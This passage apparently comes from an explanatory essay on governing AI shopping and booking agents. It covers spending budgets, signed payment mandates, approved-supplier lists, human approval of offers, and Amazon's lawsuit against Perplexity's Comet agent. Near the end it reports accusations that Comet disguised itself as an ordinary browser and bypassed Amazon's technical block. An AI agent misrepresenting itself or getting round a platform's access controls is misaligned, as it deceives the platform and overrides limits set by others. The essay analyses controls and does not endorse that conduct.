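How much a company can control depends on whose agents are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. Inside one company, the company governs every agent. On a shared platform, several companies accept common rules, and none can impose its own. On the open internet, there may be no common rules. Because the company has less control in each successive situation, it gains most by settling what it can before its agent deals with outside agents.

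Budgets are the simplest safeguard. A limit of $60 per booking and $500 per day caps the loss whichever courier the agent hires. But a budget gives the agent no information about control, and an agent with only a budget to go on will choose by price.

**Payment mandates** record what the buyer has allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses them, and Bansal and colleagues report that more than 60 organisations helped to develop it, including Mastercard and PayPal. The buyer signs each mandate cryptographically, so that others can check it and nobody can alter it unnoticed. If she is present, she signs the exact basket and price. If she isn't, she signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The first version of the protocol also let her name the permitted sellers and require that a purchase be refundable.

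This is valuable because software can bind a company to a contract that no employee has read. Requiring purchases to be refundable would have saved the retail manager from the $52 courier, and the seller would have had to meet that condition. Mandates are much weaker on everything that happens after payment. They can show that she authorised a booking, but not whether the courier's agent will stop when told.

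**Approved-supplier lists** deal with that better. The manager, or someone she trusts, tests each courier agent once and lists the good ones, and the complaints agent can then choose among them at full speed. If a test costs $400, checking five suppliers costs $2,000, well below the $6,000 a year she was losing. A person makes the important choice again, with little loss of speed. The list goes out of date whenever a supplier updates its agent. It also favours established suppliers, since a new one has to persuade somebody to test it.

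Bansal and colleagues would keep people involved in high-stakes purchases, with agents assisting them and gaining autonomy as they prove trustworthy. How people are involved matters. A manager who sees only the offer her agent has chosen, a courier for $52, will approve it. If the agent shows her three offers and whether she can cancel each one, she can choose the one she prefers.

Platforms can also refuse to deal with an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser agent that shops on other companies' websites for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and bypassing a technical block. Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a customer has the customer's permissions, and that Amazon wanted people to keep looking at advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction.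 She found that Amazon was likely to prove that Comet had accessed customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then temporarily paused the order.

Under the judge's reasoning, a customer's consent isn't enough, and a platform could require agents to identify themselves and accept limits before they trade. That would restore some of the control lost in delegation. But Amazon's interests differ from its customers'. It earns money from sponsored products, which the agents in the mock shop chose less often, and it has its own shopping assistant. A platform that can exclude any agent can exclude a well-controlled rival as well as a reckless one. A rule admitting every agent that identifies itself and keeps to published limits would protect customers without letting Amazon decide whose agent they use.
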